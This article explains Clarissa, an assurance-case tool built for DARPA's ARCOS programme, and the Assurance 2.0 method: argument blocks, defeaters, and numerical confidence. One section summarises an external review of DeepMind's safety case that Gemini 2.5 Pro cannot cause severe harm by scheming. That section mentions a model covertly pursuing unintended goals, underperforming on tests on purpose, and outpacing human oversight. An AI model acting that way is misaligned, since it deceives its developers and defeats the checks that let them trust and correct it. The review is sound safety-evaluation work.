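# Clarissa: the assurance-case tool built by Adelard, SRI and partners for DARPA's ARCOS programme

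## The DARPA programme, the team and the parts of an assurance case

Clarissa is a suite of software tools for writing and checking assurance cases. An assurance case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system has a critical property such as safety or security in a stated environment. Engineers write assurance cases for nuclear instruments, medical devices, weapons and payment systems, and their readers decide whether to put these systems into use. Clarissa stands for Consistent Logical Automated Reasoning for Integrated System Software Assurance. Honeywell, the London consultancy Adelard, the Californian research institute SRI International and the University of Texas at Dallas built the tools with funding from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). The tools implement a method called Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield of Adelard and City St George's,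 University of London, devised with John Rushby of SRI.

### The certification problem

DARPA funded Clarissa through its Automated Rapid Certification of Software (ARCOS) programme, announced in May 2019. Certification here means deciding that the risk of a piece of software is acceptable, and the US military requires it before deployment. In DARPA's *Expediting Software Certification for Military Systems, Platforms* (2019), the programme manager, Ray Richards, called the effort involved an impediment to fielding new capabilities. Evaluators reviewed piles of documentation by hand, and each brought their own expertise and biases. According to DARPA's programme page, *ARCOS*, the criteria were often vague, so evaluators had to interpret what the drafters had meant, and their verdicts varied from one evaluation to the next.

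DARPA also wanted reusable evaluations. A component that has passed review for one platform goes through review again for the next, because evaluators have no trustworthy way to combine verdicts on a system's parts into a verdict on the whole.

The programme had four technical areas, which Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Researchers ask industry for new test and measurement to determine system risk* (2019) set out at the time:

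1. Evidence generation.
2. Evidence curation, meaning a common representation for every kind of evidence.
3. Assurance generation, meaning technology that builds assurance cases automatically and technology that checks them and assesses how much confidence they deserve.
4. Quantitative assessment, which supplied progressively harder software on which to measure everyone else's progress. DARPA barred companies in this area from the other three.

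DARPA planned four years of work, starting with single software modules and ending with a realistic military system. Clarissa belonged to the programme's third area (Bloomfield, 2024, *Assuring Transformative Technologies*).

### Who did what

Honeywell led the project. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) gives the contract number as FA8750-20-C-0512 and describes SRI's work as a subcontract to Honeywell. Adelard supplied ASCE, the Assurance and Safety Case Environment, a commercial editor in which users draw a case as a diagram and attach explanatory text to its nodes. Gopal Gupta and colleagues at UT Dallas contributed s(CASP), a logic-programming engine that can query an exported case and explain its answers.

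SRI and Honeywell also worked with the University of Washington on another ARCOS project, DesCert, which concerned the development of new software (Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022). The two projects are easy to confuse because Clarissa's examples include DesCert's safety monitor for a drone autopilot.

City St George's, University of London seems to be connected to Clarissa mainly through Robin Bloomfield, who has been a professor there since 2000 and headed its Centre for Software Reliability from 2003 to 2011. According to his university staff page, *Robin Bloomfield*, he spends most of his time at Adelard, which he helped to found in 1987. The Clarissa reports list both affiliations beside his name, but the team list includes only Honeywell, Adelard, UT Dallas and SRI. The Centre's *Research Projects* page mentions neither ARCOS nor Clarissa. That page may be out of date, since its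 newest entry began in 2019, but there is no other sign that the Centre had a role. The university made a clearer contribution earlier, when it worked with Adelard to develop Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), the notation that Assurance 2.0 extends. Adelard credits both organisations on its product page.

### Arguing for safety instead of ticking off objectives

The usual alternative to an assurance case is compliance with a prescriptive standard, such as DO-178C for airliner software. Rushby (2015), in *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments*, counts 71 objectives in DO-178C for the most critical software, including that every high-level requirement be accurate, unambiguous and sufficiently detailed. The developer produces evidence for each objective and the certifier checks it. Rushby concluded that this seems to work, with no incidents due to flaws in the software's implementation.

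In *CLARISSA*, the team's 2023 conference paper, Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that DO-178C has a good track record and tells developers exactly what to produce. But they object that developers cannot see the reasons behind its prescriptions, which makes it hard to judge how much confidence compliance justifies and hard to adopt new techniques that the standard's drafters never considered. An assurance case requires the developer to write those reasons down. It may still cite compliance with DO-178C as support for a claim.

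A free-form argument can take almost any shape, and somebody has to judge it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, call this the "bewilderment of choice" and propose allowing very few shapes.

### Claims, side-claims, evidence and the five blocks

An Assurance 2.0 argument is a tree. The top node is a claim, which is a statement about the system such as "this software is fit for purpose". Layers of subclaims support it, and evidence such as test results, analyses and reviews supports the lowest subclaims. Data count as evidence only if someone has tied them to a claim.

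Each step from one level to the next is an argument block, and there are five kinds. Bloomfield reports that they came from studying real cases written without being limited to fixed kinds of block, including those for a smart sensor in the nuclear industry, an electronic funds transfer system and an e-voting machine. A small set of constructs proved expressive enough. Two of the examples below mention MC/DC coverage, a measure of how thoroughly tests exercise a program.

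| Block | What the step does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Supports a claim with a more precise, measurable one | "The software is correct" rests on "the software satisfies DO-178C" |
| Substitution | Supports a claim with a similar one about another object or another property | "The code has no unreachable parts" rests on "the tests achieved MC/DC coverage" |
| Decomposition | Divides a claim over components, hazards, periods of time and so on | "All hazards are under control" rests on one subclaim for each hazard |
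| Calculation | Computes one value from others | A database's average retrieval time follows from how often the data are in the cache and how long retrieval takes when they are not |
| Evidence incorporation | Ties evidence to a claim about what somebody measured | "The tests achieved MC/DC coverage" rests on the test results and coverage analysis |

In a typical case, concretion steps near the top turn a general claim into precise ones. Substitution steps then turn claims about abstract descriptions of the system into claims about its code, which evidence can support. Bloomfield and Rushby want two separate steps at the bottom, one to establish what was measured ("we achieved MC/DC coverage") and one above it to infer what the measurement shows ("there is no unreachable code"), so that a reviewer can accept the measurement and still dispute the inference.

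Most blocks also carry a side-claim, a statement that the step itself is legitimate. Take the decomposition over hazards. Showing that each listed hazard is under control proves little if the list is incomplete, so the side-claim says that the analysts have identified all the hazards and that the argument considers them in combination as well as singly. In logical notation the whole step reads

(side-claim ∧ subclaim₁ ∧ … ∧ subclaimₙ) ⊃ parent claim

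that is, if the side-claim and every subclaim are true, the parent claim is true. Logically the side-claim is just one more subclaim. Keeping it apart helps the reader, because it is where the author answers the question "why is this enough?"

### Theories, and the example of MC/DC

A case for a real system draws on many specialisms, and spelling all of them out inside the argument tree would make it unreadable. Bloomfield and Rushby use an example from Michael Holloway, who wrote a tutorial on assurance cases. A father wants to know whether his son's friend Tim is a safe enough driver to take the boy to a game. The argument rests on four points: Tim has met the legal requirements, has had no accidents, has a reputation for driving safely, and has nothing going on in his life that might make him drive worse than usual. Explaining why those four points were chosen and whether they are sufficient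 takes statistics and research on young male drivers. Bloomfield and Rushby would have specialists write up that material separately, and the father's argument would cite it.

In Clarissa, a theory is a separate, reusable template for part of an assurance case, with its own justification. The team's standard engineering example is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each part of a compound condition can change the outcome of a decision by itself. For a decision that needs both A and B to be true, three tests suffice: both true, only A false, and only B false. Engineers derive the tests from the requirements alone, then measure how much of the code the tests exercise. If the tests exercise all of it to this standard, the program should contain no code that the requirements did not call for.

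Only that last inference needs defending, and the defence is the same for every program. The MC/DC theory therefore explains how to run the tests and measure coverage, why the method is useful, what can go wrong and which claims it can support. The version that Varadarajan and colleagues sketch also has a precondition (the requirements-based tests are complete and cover the requirements) and lists the evidence that any user must supply, from low-level and integration tests to coverage analyses. An author who wants to claim that a program contains no unintended functions cites the theory, supplies the evidence and argues that the theory suits that program.

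Theories are the nearest Assurance 2.0 comes to DARPA's wish for reusable evaluations. Experts can examine a theory once and "pre-certify" it, in Bloomfield and Rushby's phrase, after which evaluators need only check that an author has applied it properly. A theory may concern a method, such as static analysis, or a subsystem, such as an aircraft's altitude hold. In *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) give the altitude-hold example and recommend that standards bodies publish theories instead of guidelines. A theory that suits one aircraft may not suit another, so someone still has to argue that it fits each time.

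### Valid, sound and indefeasible

Bloomfield and Rushby use three words for the quality of an argument, in senses close to those of formal logic.

An argument is *valid* when its steps fit together and every branch ends in evidence or an accepted assumption, whatever the claims mean. If a step needs claim C, the part of the tree below it must establish exactly C. ASCE largely guarantees this match, because the step that establishes a claim and the step that uses it both point to the same node in the diagram.

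A valid argument is *sound* when people judge its steps and its evidence to be correct. If an author writes "C" in a node but the justification establishes only something weaker, the diagram is still valid but the argument is unsound, and only a reader who understands the subject can notice. To judge evidence, people can use confirmation measures, which gauge how strongly the evidence favours the claim.

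A conclusion is *indefeasible* when it is so well supported that no credible new information would change the judgement. Indefeasibility is the stopping rule for an assurance case. Developers may stop work on the case, and evaluators may accept it, when they have refuted each recorded reason for doubt (a "defeater") or explicitly accepted that doubt as negligible.

They also want each step to be deductive where possible, so that the truth of the subclaims and side-claim guarantees the truth of the parent. In an inductive step, the subclaims only make the parent likely. Such a step always contains some unstated doubt, since otherwise it would be deductive, and they would rather remove that doubt or at least name it. They also argue that if all the steps are deductive, a reader can treat the finished argument as an informal proof, though its conclusion is only plausible because its premises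 are not certain. Where an author cannot avoid an inductive step, the 2024 summary says it should be flagged and treated with special care.

### The case against deductive arguments

The philosopher Trudy Govier coined the name "natural language deductivism" for this style as a put-down, because it represents ordinary argument poorly. Bloomfield and Rushby accept the label "with pride". They reply that their subject is the structured argument of an assurance case, not the give and take of debate.

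A more damaging criticism came from within safety engineering, some years before Clarissa. Patrick Graydon's 2015 survey, *Formal Assurance Arguments*, reviewed twenty papers that proposed making assurance arguments more formal, three of them by Rushby. None offered substantial evidence that formality brought a benefit, or even that it would solve a problem engineers actually have. Graydon, who had by then moved to NASA, credited only Rushby with saying candidly that the benefit was still a hypothesis.

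Graydon's example is the same hazard argument. Its premises are that engineers identified hazards adequately and that every identified hazard is under control, but an accident from an unidentified hazard can still refute the conclusion. Changing the first premise to "all hazards have been identified" makes the step deductive, but Graydon argues that this "would merely relocate the unavoidable induction". The criticism applies directly to Assurance 2.0, which uses that premise as its side-claim. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest supporting the side-claim with evidence that a competent team diligently applied an accepted method of hazard analysis, but this does not guarantee that the team found every hazard.

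Checking an argument's form also misses the mistakes people make. Graydon cites an earlier review of three safety arguments that found 45 fallacies of seven kinds. None of the kinds was strictly an error of form. The most common, with 16 instances, was giving reasons irrelevant to the claim. Graydon also shows a small computer program that confuses two meanings of "bank": it "proves" that the Desert Bank is beside a river because it is a bank and banks are beside rivers.

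Bloomfield and Rushby agree with Graydon that soundness needs human judgement, and that evidence enters an argument by an assessment of its weight and not by proof. Because they keep their claims in ordinary language, they also partly avoid the problem Graydon raised, that formal logic shuts out managers and safety assessors. They disagree mainly over whether it helps to move the uncertainty into a labelled side-claim. It plausibly does, since a reviewer who reads "all hazards have been identified" knows what to challenge. But that is a prediction about how reviewers behave, and Graydon proposed ways to test such predictions, for example by timing volunteers as they review arguments and counting the errors they miss.

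The closest thing to a direct reply is a sentence in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby's manifesto for the method, in which they plan to evaluate the approach along the lines of Graydon's ideas, including within ARCOS. The 2023 conference paper demonstrates the tools on a drone autopilot and reports no comparison of that kind. Until someone runs one, the benefit of deductive steps to reviewers remains a reasonable conjecture. (Graydon and Holloway's joint criticism has a different target, the methods that put a number on confidence in a case.)

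### Where to get the tool

Bloomfield and Rushby's web page on the method, *Assurance 2.0*, refers readers to Adelard, now part of NCC Group, for the combined product, Clarissa/ASCE. Adelard sells ASCE under that name, with a CAE format called ASCAD 2.0 that follows Assurance 2.0. Its product page lists automated checks of a case's structure but does not mention Clarissa, the link to s(CASP) or the assistant that builds parts of a case from theories, so a buyer would need to ask whether the licence includes them.

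The ARCOS Tool Portal, a website for tools from the programme, is a less certain route to Clarissa. Vanderbilt University's *ARCOS Tool Portal Now Open* promises tools for developing assurance cases but does not name Clarissa. A later Vanderbilt notice, *Now Available on the ARCOS Tool Portal*, announces RACK, an evidence-curation system from GE Aerospace and Galois.

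## Defeaters and how they change the status of a claim

Clarissa records each reason to doubt an assurance case as a defeater. The defeater appears in the argument diagram as a red oval pointing to the claim, argument step, piece of evidence or other defeater in doubt.

### From a vague doubt to a decision

A defeater can start as a vague doubt, such as "I think there is something wrong here", an example from Bloomfield and colleagues. Someone then investigates and either dismisses the doubt or refines it into a specific counter-claim, such as "the justification for this step is inadequate". The counter-claim can have its own supporting argument, called a subcase, built from the same blocks as the main case. According to Varadarajan and colleagues, most of the defeaters in the team's drone autopilot case concerned inadequate justifications or missing evidence.

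If the doubt proves groundless, developers refute the defeater with a second defeater against it or with evidence that contradicts it. If the doubt proves right, the defeater is "sustained" and they must repair the argument, and perhaps the system. They can then mark the defeater "addressed", which turns it and its subcase into a comment. Because the argument around it has changed, the comment may be hard to follow. They should therefore add a note on the original problem or rework the subcase to show why the doubt no longer applies.

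Some true doubts do not lead to a repair. For example, a system designed to survive two faults might one day have three. Developers can accept this as a residual doubt if the risk is small enough, and Bloomfield and Rushby propose three levels of risk. A significant doubt is too risky to accept. A minor doubt is tolerable alone, but the risk from many can add up, so ten might be acceptable and a hundred not. Negligible doubts are tolerable even in large numbers. For now, experts have to decide where the thresholds lie.

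A full refutation can be tedious, so Bloomfield and Rushby also let developers mark a defeater as addressed without finishing one, provided they write an explanation. This is practical, but "addressed" may then mean anything from a complete counter-argument to a paragraph of prose.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to the most capable AI systems. Because new threats can appear after deployment, it proposes a way to rank defeaters so that teams investigate the most significant first.

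### Why Clarissa keeps refuted defeaters

Clarissa keeps a refuted defeater, even though it has no effect on the main argument, because a later reviewer may have the same doubt and will want to see the answer. *Defeater Cards* (2026) similarly argues that a written rationale matters most when someone dismisses a defeater, because it lets reviewers audit the reasoning.

There is some disagreement about whether reviewers should see defeaters and their subcases. Bloomfield and others quote their colleague Shankar as saying that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate". Clarissa can therefore hide the defeaters and subcases.

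Defeaters are also meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The people who write an assurance case have often built the system too. Bloomfield and colleagues want these writers to raise doubts deliberately and pursue them vigorously, and compare this to trying to falsify a scientific theory.

Counting defeaters is a poor way to judge how well an author has looked for and resolved them. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains that Goodenough and colleagues, who developed an earlier method based on defeaters, proposed a score written x|y, where y is the number of defeaters and x the number resolved. An author could go from 8|10 to 18|20 by adding ten trivial defeaters and resolving them. Varadarajan and colleagues say that in Assurance 2.0 the quality of defeaters and the diligence of the search matter,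 not the number of defeaters. But a biased author can still overlook important defeaters, so the search probably works best when outsiders raise some of them.

### True, false and unsupported

Clarissa's rules give every claim one of three values: true, false or unsupported. A claim is unsupported when the argument for it is incomplete or an unresolved defeater calls it into question. The values show which parts of a case are still open, but not who is right about a contested claim.

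Values propagate upward from the bottom of the argument. An *exact* defeater states the negation of the claim it points to, while an ordinary (or "exploratory") defeater only casts doubt on its target.

| Part of the case | Value |
|---|---|
| Assumption | True |
| Claim with nothing beneath it | Unsupported |
| Defeater accepted as a residual doubt | False |
| Claim supported by an ordinary block | True if the side-claim and all subclaims are true; otherwise unsupported |
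| Claim with an ordinary defeater | Unaffected if the defeater is false; otherwise unsupported |
| Claim with an exact defeater | False if the defeater is true, true if it is false, unsupported if it is unsupported |

An ordinary defeater that points to a step or to evidence affects the claim directly above and overrides any support that claim already has. Even if the defeater is true, the claim becomes unsupported rather than false, because a claim with a poor justification may still be true. Claims are written in ordinary English, so Clarissa cannot recognise by itself when a defeater exactly negates a claim, and the user has to label the defeater as exact.

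Clarissa assumes every step is sound until someone attaches a defeater. It has no checkbox for recording that someone has examined a step and found it sound. Bloomfield and colleagues prefer this approach because a defeater records the reason for the objection. The drawback is that a step nobody has read looks the same as one experts have examined closely.

A false subclaim does not make its parent false, because an ordinary block only establishes that the parent is true if the subclaims and side-claim are true. Inferring "if not A then not B" from "if A then B" is a fallacy called denying the antecedent. Suppose a developer argues that a program has no unreachable code because its tests achieved MC/DC coverage. If the tests fell short, the developer has lost a reason to believe this claim, but the program may still have no unreachable code.

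The inference is legitimate when the subclaims are equivalent to the parent claim. Clarissa does not interpret what claims mean, so it does not make the inference even then. Bloomfield and colleagues advise authors to use an exact defeater in such cases.

### The electric light, node by node

The defeaters report illustrates the rules with an electrician who has just installed a light.

1. The top claim, "the light is OK", rests on three subclaims: the bulb is OK, the switch is OK and the wiring is OK. All three are true.
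2. A side-claim states that there is nothing else to check. It has its own support and is also true, so the top claim is true.
3. Someone attaches an ordinary defeater to the side-claim, objecting that cases are missing. The light may work today and fail soon.
4. Beneath the defeater are three possibilities: the bulb soon wears out, the switch soon wears out, or the wiring soon fails. Any one would justify the objection, so the author joins them with "or" in a *disjunctive decomposition*. Its parent is true if the side-claim (where there is one) and at least one subclaim are true, and otherwise unsupported.
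5. An exact defeater, "the bulb has a long life", challenges the first possibility. Evidence shows that the bulb is an LED, so this defeater is true and "the bulb soon wears out" becomes false.
6. Nobody has investigated the switch or the wiring, so those two possibilities are unsupported.
7. None of the three possibilities is true, which leaves the ordinary defeater unsupported.
8. An unsupported defeater makes its target unsupported, so the side-claim loses its value of true.
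9. The top claim depends on the side-claim, so it becomes unsupported too.

This means that the case has not dealt with future failure, not that the light is faulty. The electrician can repair the case by defining "OK" to include working for a specified time and then arguing for that as well.

Bloomfield and colleagues deliberately made the example elaborate. They say that in practice the assumption "light could fail in the near future" would be enough to sustain the defeater and prompt the same repair. The top claim became unsupported at step 3, as soon as someone attached the defeater, and the work on the bulb did not change that.

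### Arguing by elimination

Some engineers prefer to build the whole case by trying to refute every reason why the system could be unsafe. Weinstock, Goodenough and Klein developed this method, called eliminative argumentation, from an idea of Francis Bacon's. Bloomfield and colleagues cite reports of its successful use on real systems, including the machine protection system of CERN's Large Hadron Collider.

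In Clarissa, the assurance case's author writes the claim "the system is safe" and attaches the exact defeater "the system is unsafe". Below the defeater, a disjunctive decomposition lists possible reasons the system might be unsafe. One is that the software could generate a runtime exception, which static analysis (automated examination of the code) can rule out. If "the system is unsafe" turns out to be false, then "the system is safe" is true.

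The reasons need "or" because of a rule of logic known as De Morgan's law. If safety depends on A, B and C all holding, the failure of any one is enough for danger:

¬(A ∧ B ∧ C) ≡ ¬A ∨ ¬B ∨ ¬C

Bloomfield and colleagues caution in a footnote that turning a positive argument around like this can commit the fallacy of denying the antecedent. Whoever writes the assurance case has to justify separately that safety requires A, B and C.

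They see little use for "or" in positive arguments. Suppose a system has two redundant parts, either of which can keep it safe. An author who writes "part A works or part B works" could show only that A works and never consider what happens when it fails. The argument should cover three cases: only A works, only B works, and both work, since they might interfere with each other. They make an exception for reusable templates, where an author picks whichever option fits the system. In the light example, either an LED or a 10,000-hour rating on the label would show that the bulb has a long life.

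### A gap in the printed rules

An eliminative argument of this form cannot succeed if the rules are followed literally. Suppose the author refutes every listed reason why the system could be unsafe, making each one false. The disjunctive rule makes the parent true if one of the reasons is true and "otherwise" unsupported. "The system is unsafe" is therefore unsupported, and so is "the system is safe". Similarly, if the electrician in the light example also proved that the switch and wiring would last, the defeater would still be unsupported and would still block the top claim.

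The rest of the defeaters report, including its translation of the rules into a logic program, does not fill the gap. The companion report on confidence confirms the gap. Bloomfield and Rushby write there that only contradicting evidence or an exact defeater can show a claim to be false, and a disjunctive decomposition is neither.

Caution is justified here because any reason listed in the block would make the system unsafe, but the list may be incomplete. Refuting every reason on it therefore does not prove the system safe. A better rule would make the parent false when all the reasons are false and a true side-claim establishes that there are no others.

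Until then, an author could attach another exact defeater, "the system is not unsafe", to "the system is unsafe" and support it by showing that each danger is absent. This would make the top claim true, but the result is just a positive argument under two negations. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that with such a cascade "we have achieved nothing". Manually marking the defeater as addressed works for the light, where the defeater is only a commentary on the main argument. In an eliminative case the exact defeater is the main argument, so turning it into a comment would remove the top claim's support.

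### How Goal Structuring Notation handles challenges

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), another way to draw assurance cases, has a "dialectic extension" with a similar purpose. The extension distinguishes rebuttals, which are supported counter-arguments, from undercutting defeaters, which challenge an argument by bringing in further facts (*LLMs as Judges*, 2025). A challenge is a special arrow that can point to a node or another arrow, and a large X marks whatever it defeats.

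Bloomfield and colleagues note that GSN has no "unsupported" value. The GSN standard also treats the effect of a defeat on the rest of the case as "a matter for expert judgement" and expects that people will more likely restructure the argument at that point. Bloomfield and colleagues think Clarissa strikes the best balance between usefulness and rigour. Its rules have a clear advantage in a large case, where a person could easily miss a claim that depends on a contested one. The advantage is smaller for refuting a long list of dangers, since the printed rules cannot complete the refutation without a manual decision.

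### What the software could do

The team's publications differ on how much of this Clarissa could do. In October 2023, Varadarajan and colleagues wrote that they had extended the tools to refutational reasoning, which can find claims false, with defeaters at several levels. The confidence report of 6 May 2024 likewise describes a plugin that checks validity by this method. But in the defeaters report, dated 28 May 2024, the rules on refutation begin with a note that the implementation "does not currently support refutational reasoning".

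The note is the most specific of the three statements and probably the most reliable. If it is right, the software in May 2024 could show which claims a defeater put in doubt but could not determine that a claim was false.

It is unclear whether this has changed. Rushby's web page, *Assurance 2.0*, lists defeaters among Clarissa's tools without mentioning refutation. Adelard advertises that ASCE 5.1 can show, hide, filter and export defeaters, none of which requires refutation. A prospective user could check by putting an exact defeater on a claim, marking the defeater as an assumption, and seeing whether the claim becomes false.

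### The review of DeepMind's safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six external reviewers used Assurance 2.0 to challenge a safety case written by Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The reviewers came from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, City St George's and SaferAI, and each worked about one day a week for three months.

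DeepMind's argument has two branches. The first is that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm: stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances that it can use. The second is that the model lacks at least one of these abilities, and the evidence for this is its performance in tests.

The reviewers first read the case separately and noted their doubts. They then checked its scope and logic, modelled the system and its surroundings, traced how the system could cause harm, weighed the evidence and wrote counter-cases. Their appendix on logical validity lists 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already acknowledged. DeepMind considered its own list important but expected the case to hold in the near future. That falls short of Assurance 2.0, which requires the developer to assess each remaining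 risk and explain why it is acceptable.

One new objection was that the top claim covers all severe harm from a misaligned model, while the argument covers only scheming. Another was that a model with little situational awareness could still do damage if its prompt or tools supplied the missing information. DeepMind also had not defined "severe harm", described the deployed system or said whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind or all of Google.

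The reviewers also disputed the premise that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Their clearest counter-examples were the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems in 2024 and the software error that lost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. Both were accidents, so they count against the broad wording of DeepMind's claim more than against its argument about deliberate, covert sabotage. Knight Capital's loss was also below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, which was $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

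Each of the three counter-cases gathers several objections into an argument against something the case depends on:

- **Tests.** Behavioural tests cannot establish that the model lacks the dangerous abilities, partly because it might underperform on purpose.
- **Human oversight.** DeepMind does not say what the oversight consists of, and AI systems can act faster and produce more than people can review.
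- **Testing the product alone.** Safety also depends on how the company controls changes to the model, protects its tests from tampering and governs itself.

The reviewers' counter-cases work like ordinary defeaters, which leave the top claim unsupported without showing that it is false. The reviewers do not argue that the model will cause severe harm.

Weighing the evidence was less productive. The reviewers found that the tests only weakly supported the claim that the model lacked these abilities in real deployment. The two people who did this work valued the discipline but said its outputs "were not directly useful".

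The review shows that a small outside team can use the method to find serious problems. It is weaker evidence that the team found them because of the method. Many of the concerns were already apparent on the first, unstructured reading, although the team had studied Assurance 2.0 the week before. No second team reviewed the case without the method, and Bloomfield, one of the reviewers, co-invented it. The reviewers held the case to the standard for a deployment decision while acknowledging that DeepMind may have intended it only as research.

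DeepMind clarified the top claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft. Barrett and colleagues report no reply to their findings. Their paper mentions neither Clarissa nor ASCE, so the review tested the method, not the software.

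## Evidence and numerical confidence

Developers can answer every defeater raised and still have weak evidence for their claims. People using Assurance 2.0 are therefore expected to judge what the evidence measures and how much it adds to what they already believed. Clarissa can then combine their confidence estimates into a figure for the top claim.

### Measured claims and useful claims

In the MC/DC example, the two steps that bring in the evidence fit together like this, from top to bottom:

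1. The useful claim: "there is no unreachable code".
2. A substitution block, which cites the MC/DC theory.
3. The measured claim: "the tests achieved MC/DC coverage".
4. An evidence incorporation block.
5. The test results and coverage analysis.

Each block can have its own side-claim. The lower block's side-claim concerns where the evidence came from, for example whether engineers tested the real software and could trust the oracle that decides whether a test has passed. The upper block's side-claim concerns the inference, and might require engineers to measure coverage on the executable code rather than the source code.

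Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, illustrate the distinction with a story from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to support armouring the fuselage. But the measurements came only from planes that had survived, so they showed that a plane could take heavy damage to the fuselage and still get home. The statistician Abraham Wald advised putting armour where there were no holes, because planes hit there had not come back.

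Evidence can also contradict a useful claim. If the coverage analysis finds a block of code that no input can reach, the measured claim, "the analysis found an unreachable block", is true and the useful claim, "there is no unreachable code", is false. The claims above the useful claim then become unsupported. Incomplete coverage would only have left the useful claim unsupported, not made it false.

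### How much the evidence adds

Counter-evidence is rarely that clear-cut, and neither is support. The obvious measure of confidence is P(C|E), the probability of the useful claim C given the evidence E. But this can be high simply because C was already probable. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend confirmation measures, which show what the evidence contributed. Two of them are:

Keynes(C,E) = log [P(C|E) / P(C)]

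Good(C,E) = log [P(E|C) / P(E|not C)]

Keynes's measure compares the probability of the claim before and after considering the evidence. Good's measure compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Both take the logarithm of a ratio, so supporting evidence scores above zero, irrelevant evidence zero and contrary evidence below zero.

Three constructed cases show how they behave. The last two columns give the ratios before taking logarithms.

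| Evidence | P(C) | P(E\|C) | P(E\|not C) | P(C\|E) | Keynes ratio | Good ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Worthless | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| Contrary | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.011 |

In the first case, the overall probability of seeing the evidence is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6, so the claim's new probability is 0.45 / 0.6 = 0.75. In the second case, 90% of programs pass a check whether or not the claim about them is true, so passing it leaves the probability at 0.95 and both measures at zero. Anyone who looked only at the 0.95 would think the evidence was strong. In the third case, the evidence counts so strongly against the claim that an evaluator could reasonably treat the claim as false.

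*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives a less extreme example with invented probabilities. Software that passes its tests is 99.49% likely to be correct, but it was already about 98.5% likely to be correct before testing. Correct software passes 98.53% of the time and incorrect software passes 33.07% of the time, a Good ratio of only about 3. The ratio is low partly because the test oracle is poor. If engineers first check that the specification is testable, incorrect software passes only 13.33% of the time and the ratio rises to about 7.5.

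Evaluators can choose from a scale on which "neutral" stands for 0.5 and "confident" for 0.9, instead of supplying exact probabilities. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that moving from neutral to confident gives a Keynes score of 0.26, which they call "rather lukewarm". This seems harsh, since even moving from neutral to certainty would score only 0.30. Keynes's ratio can never exceed 1/P(C), so a single pass mark would penalise evidence for claims that were already likely. Good's measure has no such ceiling. Bloomfield and Rushby advise against using any particular score as a rigid criterion.

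The measures also help in choosing what evidence to collect next. After a successful round of tests, another success is unsurprising and adds little. A different kind of evidence, such as static analysis, adds more if its result would be surprising given the tests alone but expected if the claim is true.

Sceptics doubt that people can make such estimates, and often cite an experiment about a woman called Linda. Told that Linda is a former student activist, most people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Bloomfield and Rushby favour the explanation that people were judging, correctly, how well the description supports each statement. But they warn that an evaluator should not accept "feminist bank teller" on this evidence, because nothing in it suggests that Linda works in a bank.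 The same intuition could lead an evaluator to accept a claim when only half of it has support.

### Adding up the doubts

Clarissa's original method for combining confidence starts from *doubt*, which is 1 minus confidence. The doubt in a parent claim is at most the sum of the doubts in its subclaims and side-claim. Take four supports with confidences of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.99:

0.01 + 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.07

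Confidence in the parent is therefore at least 0.93.

The rule does not require the supports to be independent. For two supports A and B, the probability that at least one is false is

P(not A) + P(not B) − P(neither is true)

Leaving out the last term can only make the total doubt too high, however closely the two failures are connected. Clarissa's other method, multiplying the confidences, assumes independence in its simple form. In this example it gives 0.932, almost the same answer.

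The caution becomes a problem in a large case. A hundred supports with 0.99 confidence each give a total doubt of 1, so the rule shows only that confidence is at least zero, which is true of any case. The rule also ignores the structure of the argument, because it adds up the doubts at the bottom to get the doubt at the top. Deleting a piece of evidence removes its doubt from the sum and so raises the calculated confidence, unless someone notices that the argument no longer holds together.

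In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending either calculation for general use. They now choose a formula according to how the subclaims support the parent. Their summary applies the formulas to three subclaims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8:

| How the subclaims relate | Calculation | Confidence in parent |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, dependence unknown | Add the doubts | 0.55 |
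| All needed, independent | Multiply the confidences | 0.612 |
| Each depends on the ones before | Multiply each confidence given the earlier subclaims (0.9, 0.89 and 0.95) | 0.761 |
| Each covers an equal, separate share of the risk | Average the confidences | 0.85 |
| All remove the same concerns | Take the highest confidence | 0.9 |
| Each supports the parent independently | Multiply the doubts | 0.997 |

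The results range from 0.55 to 0.997, so choosing the wrong row could change the result far more than a small error in the estimates. For more complicated dependencies, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of which probabilities depend on which, but a person has to design one for each argument.

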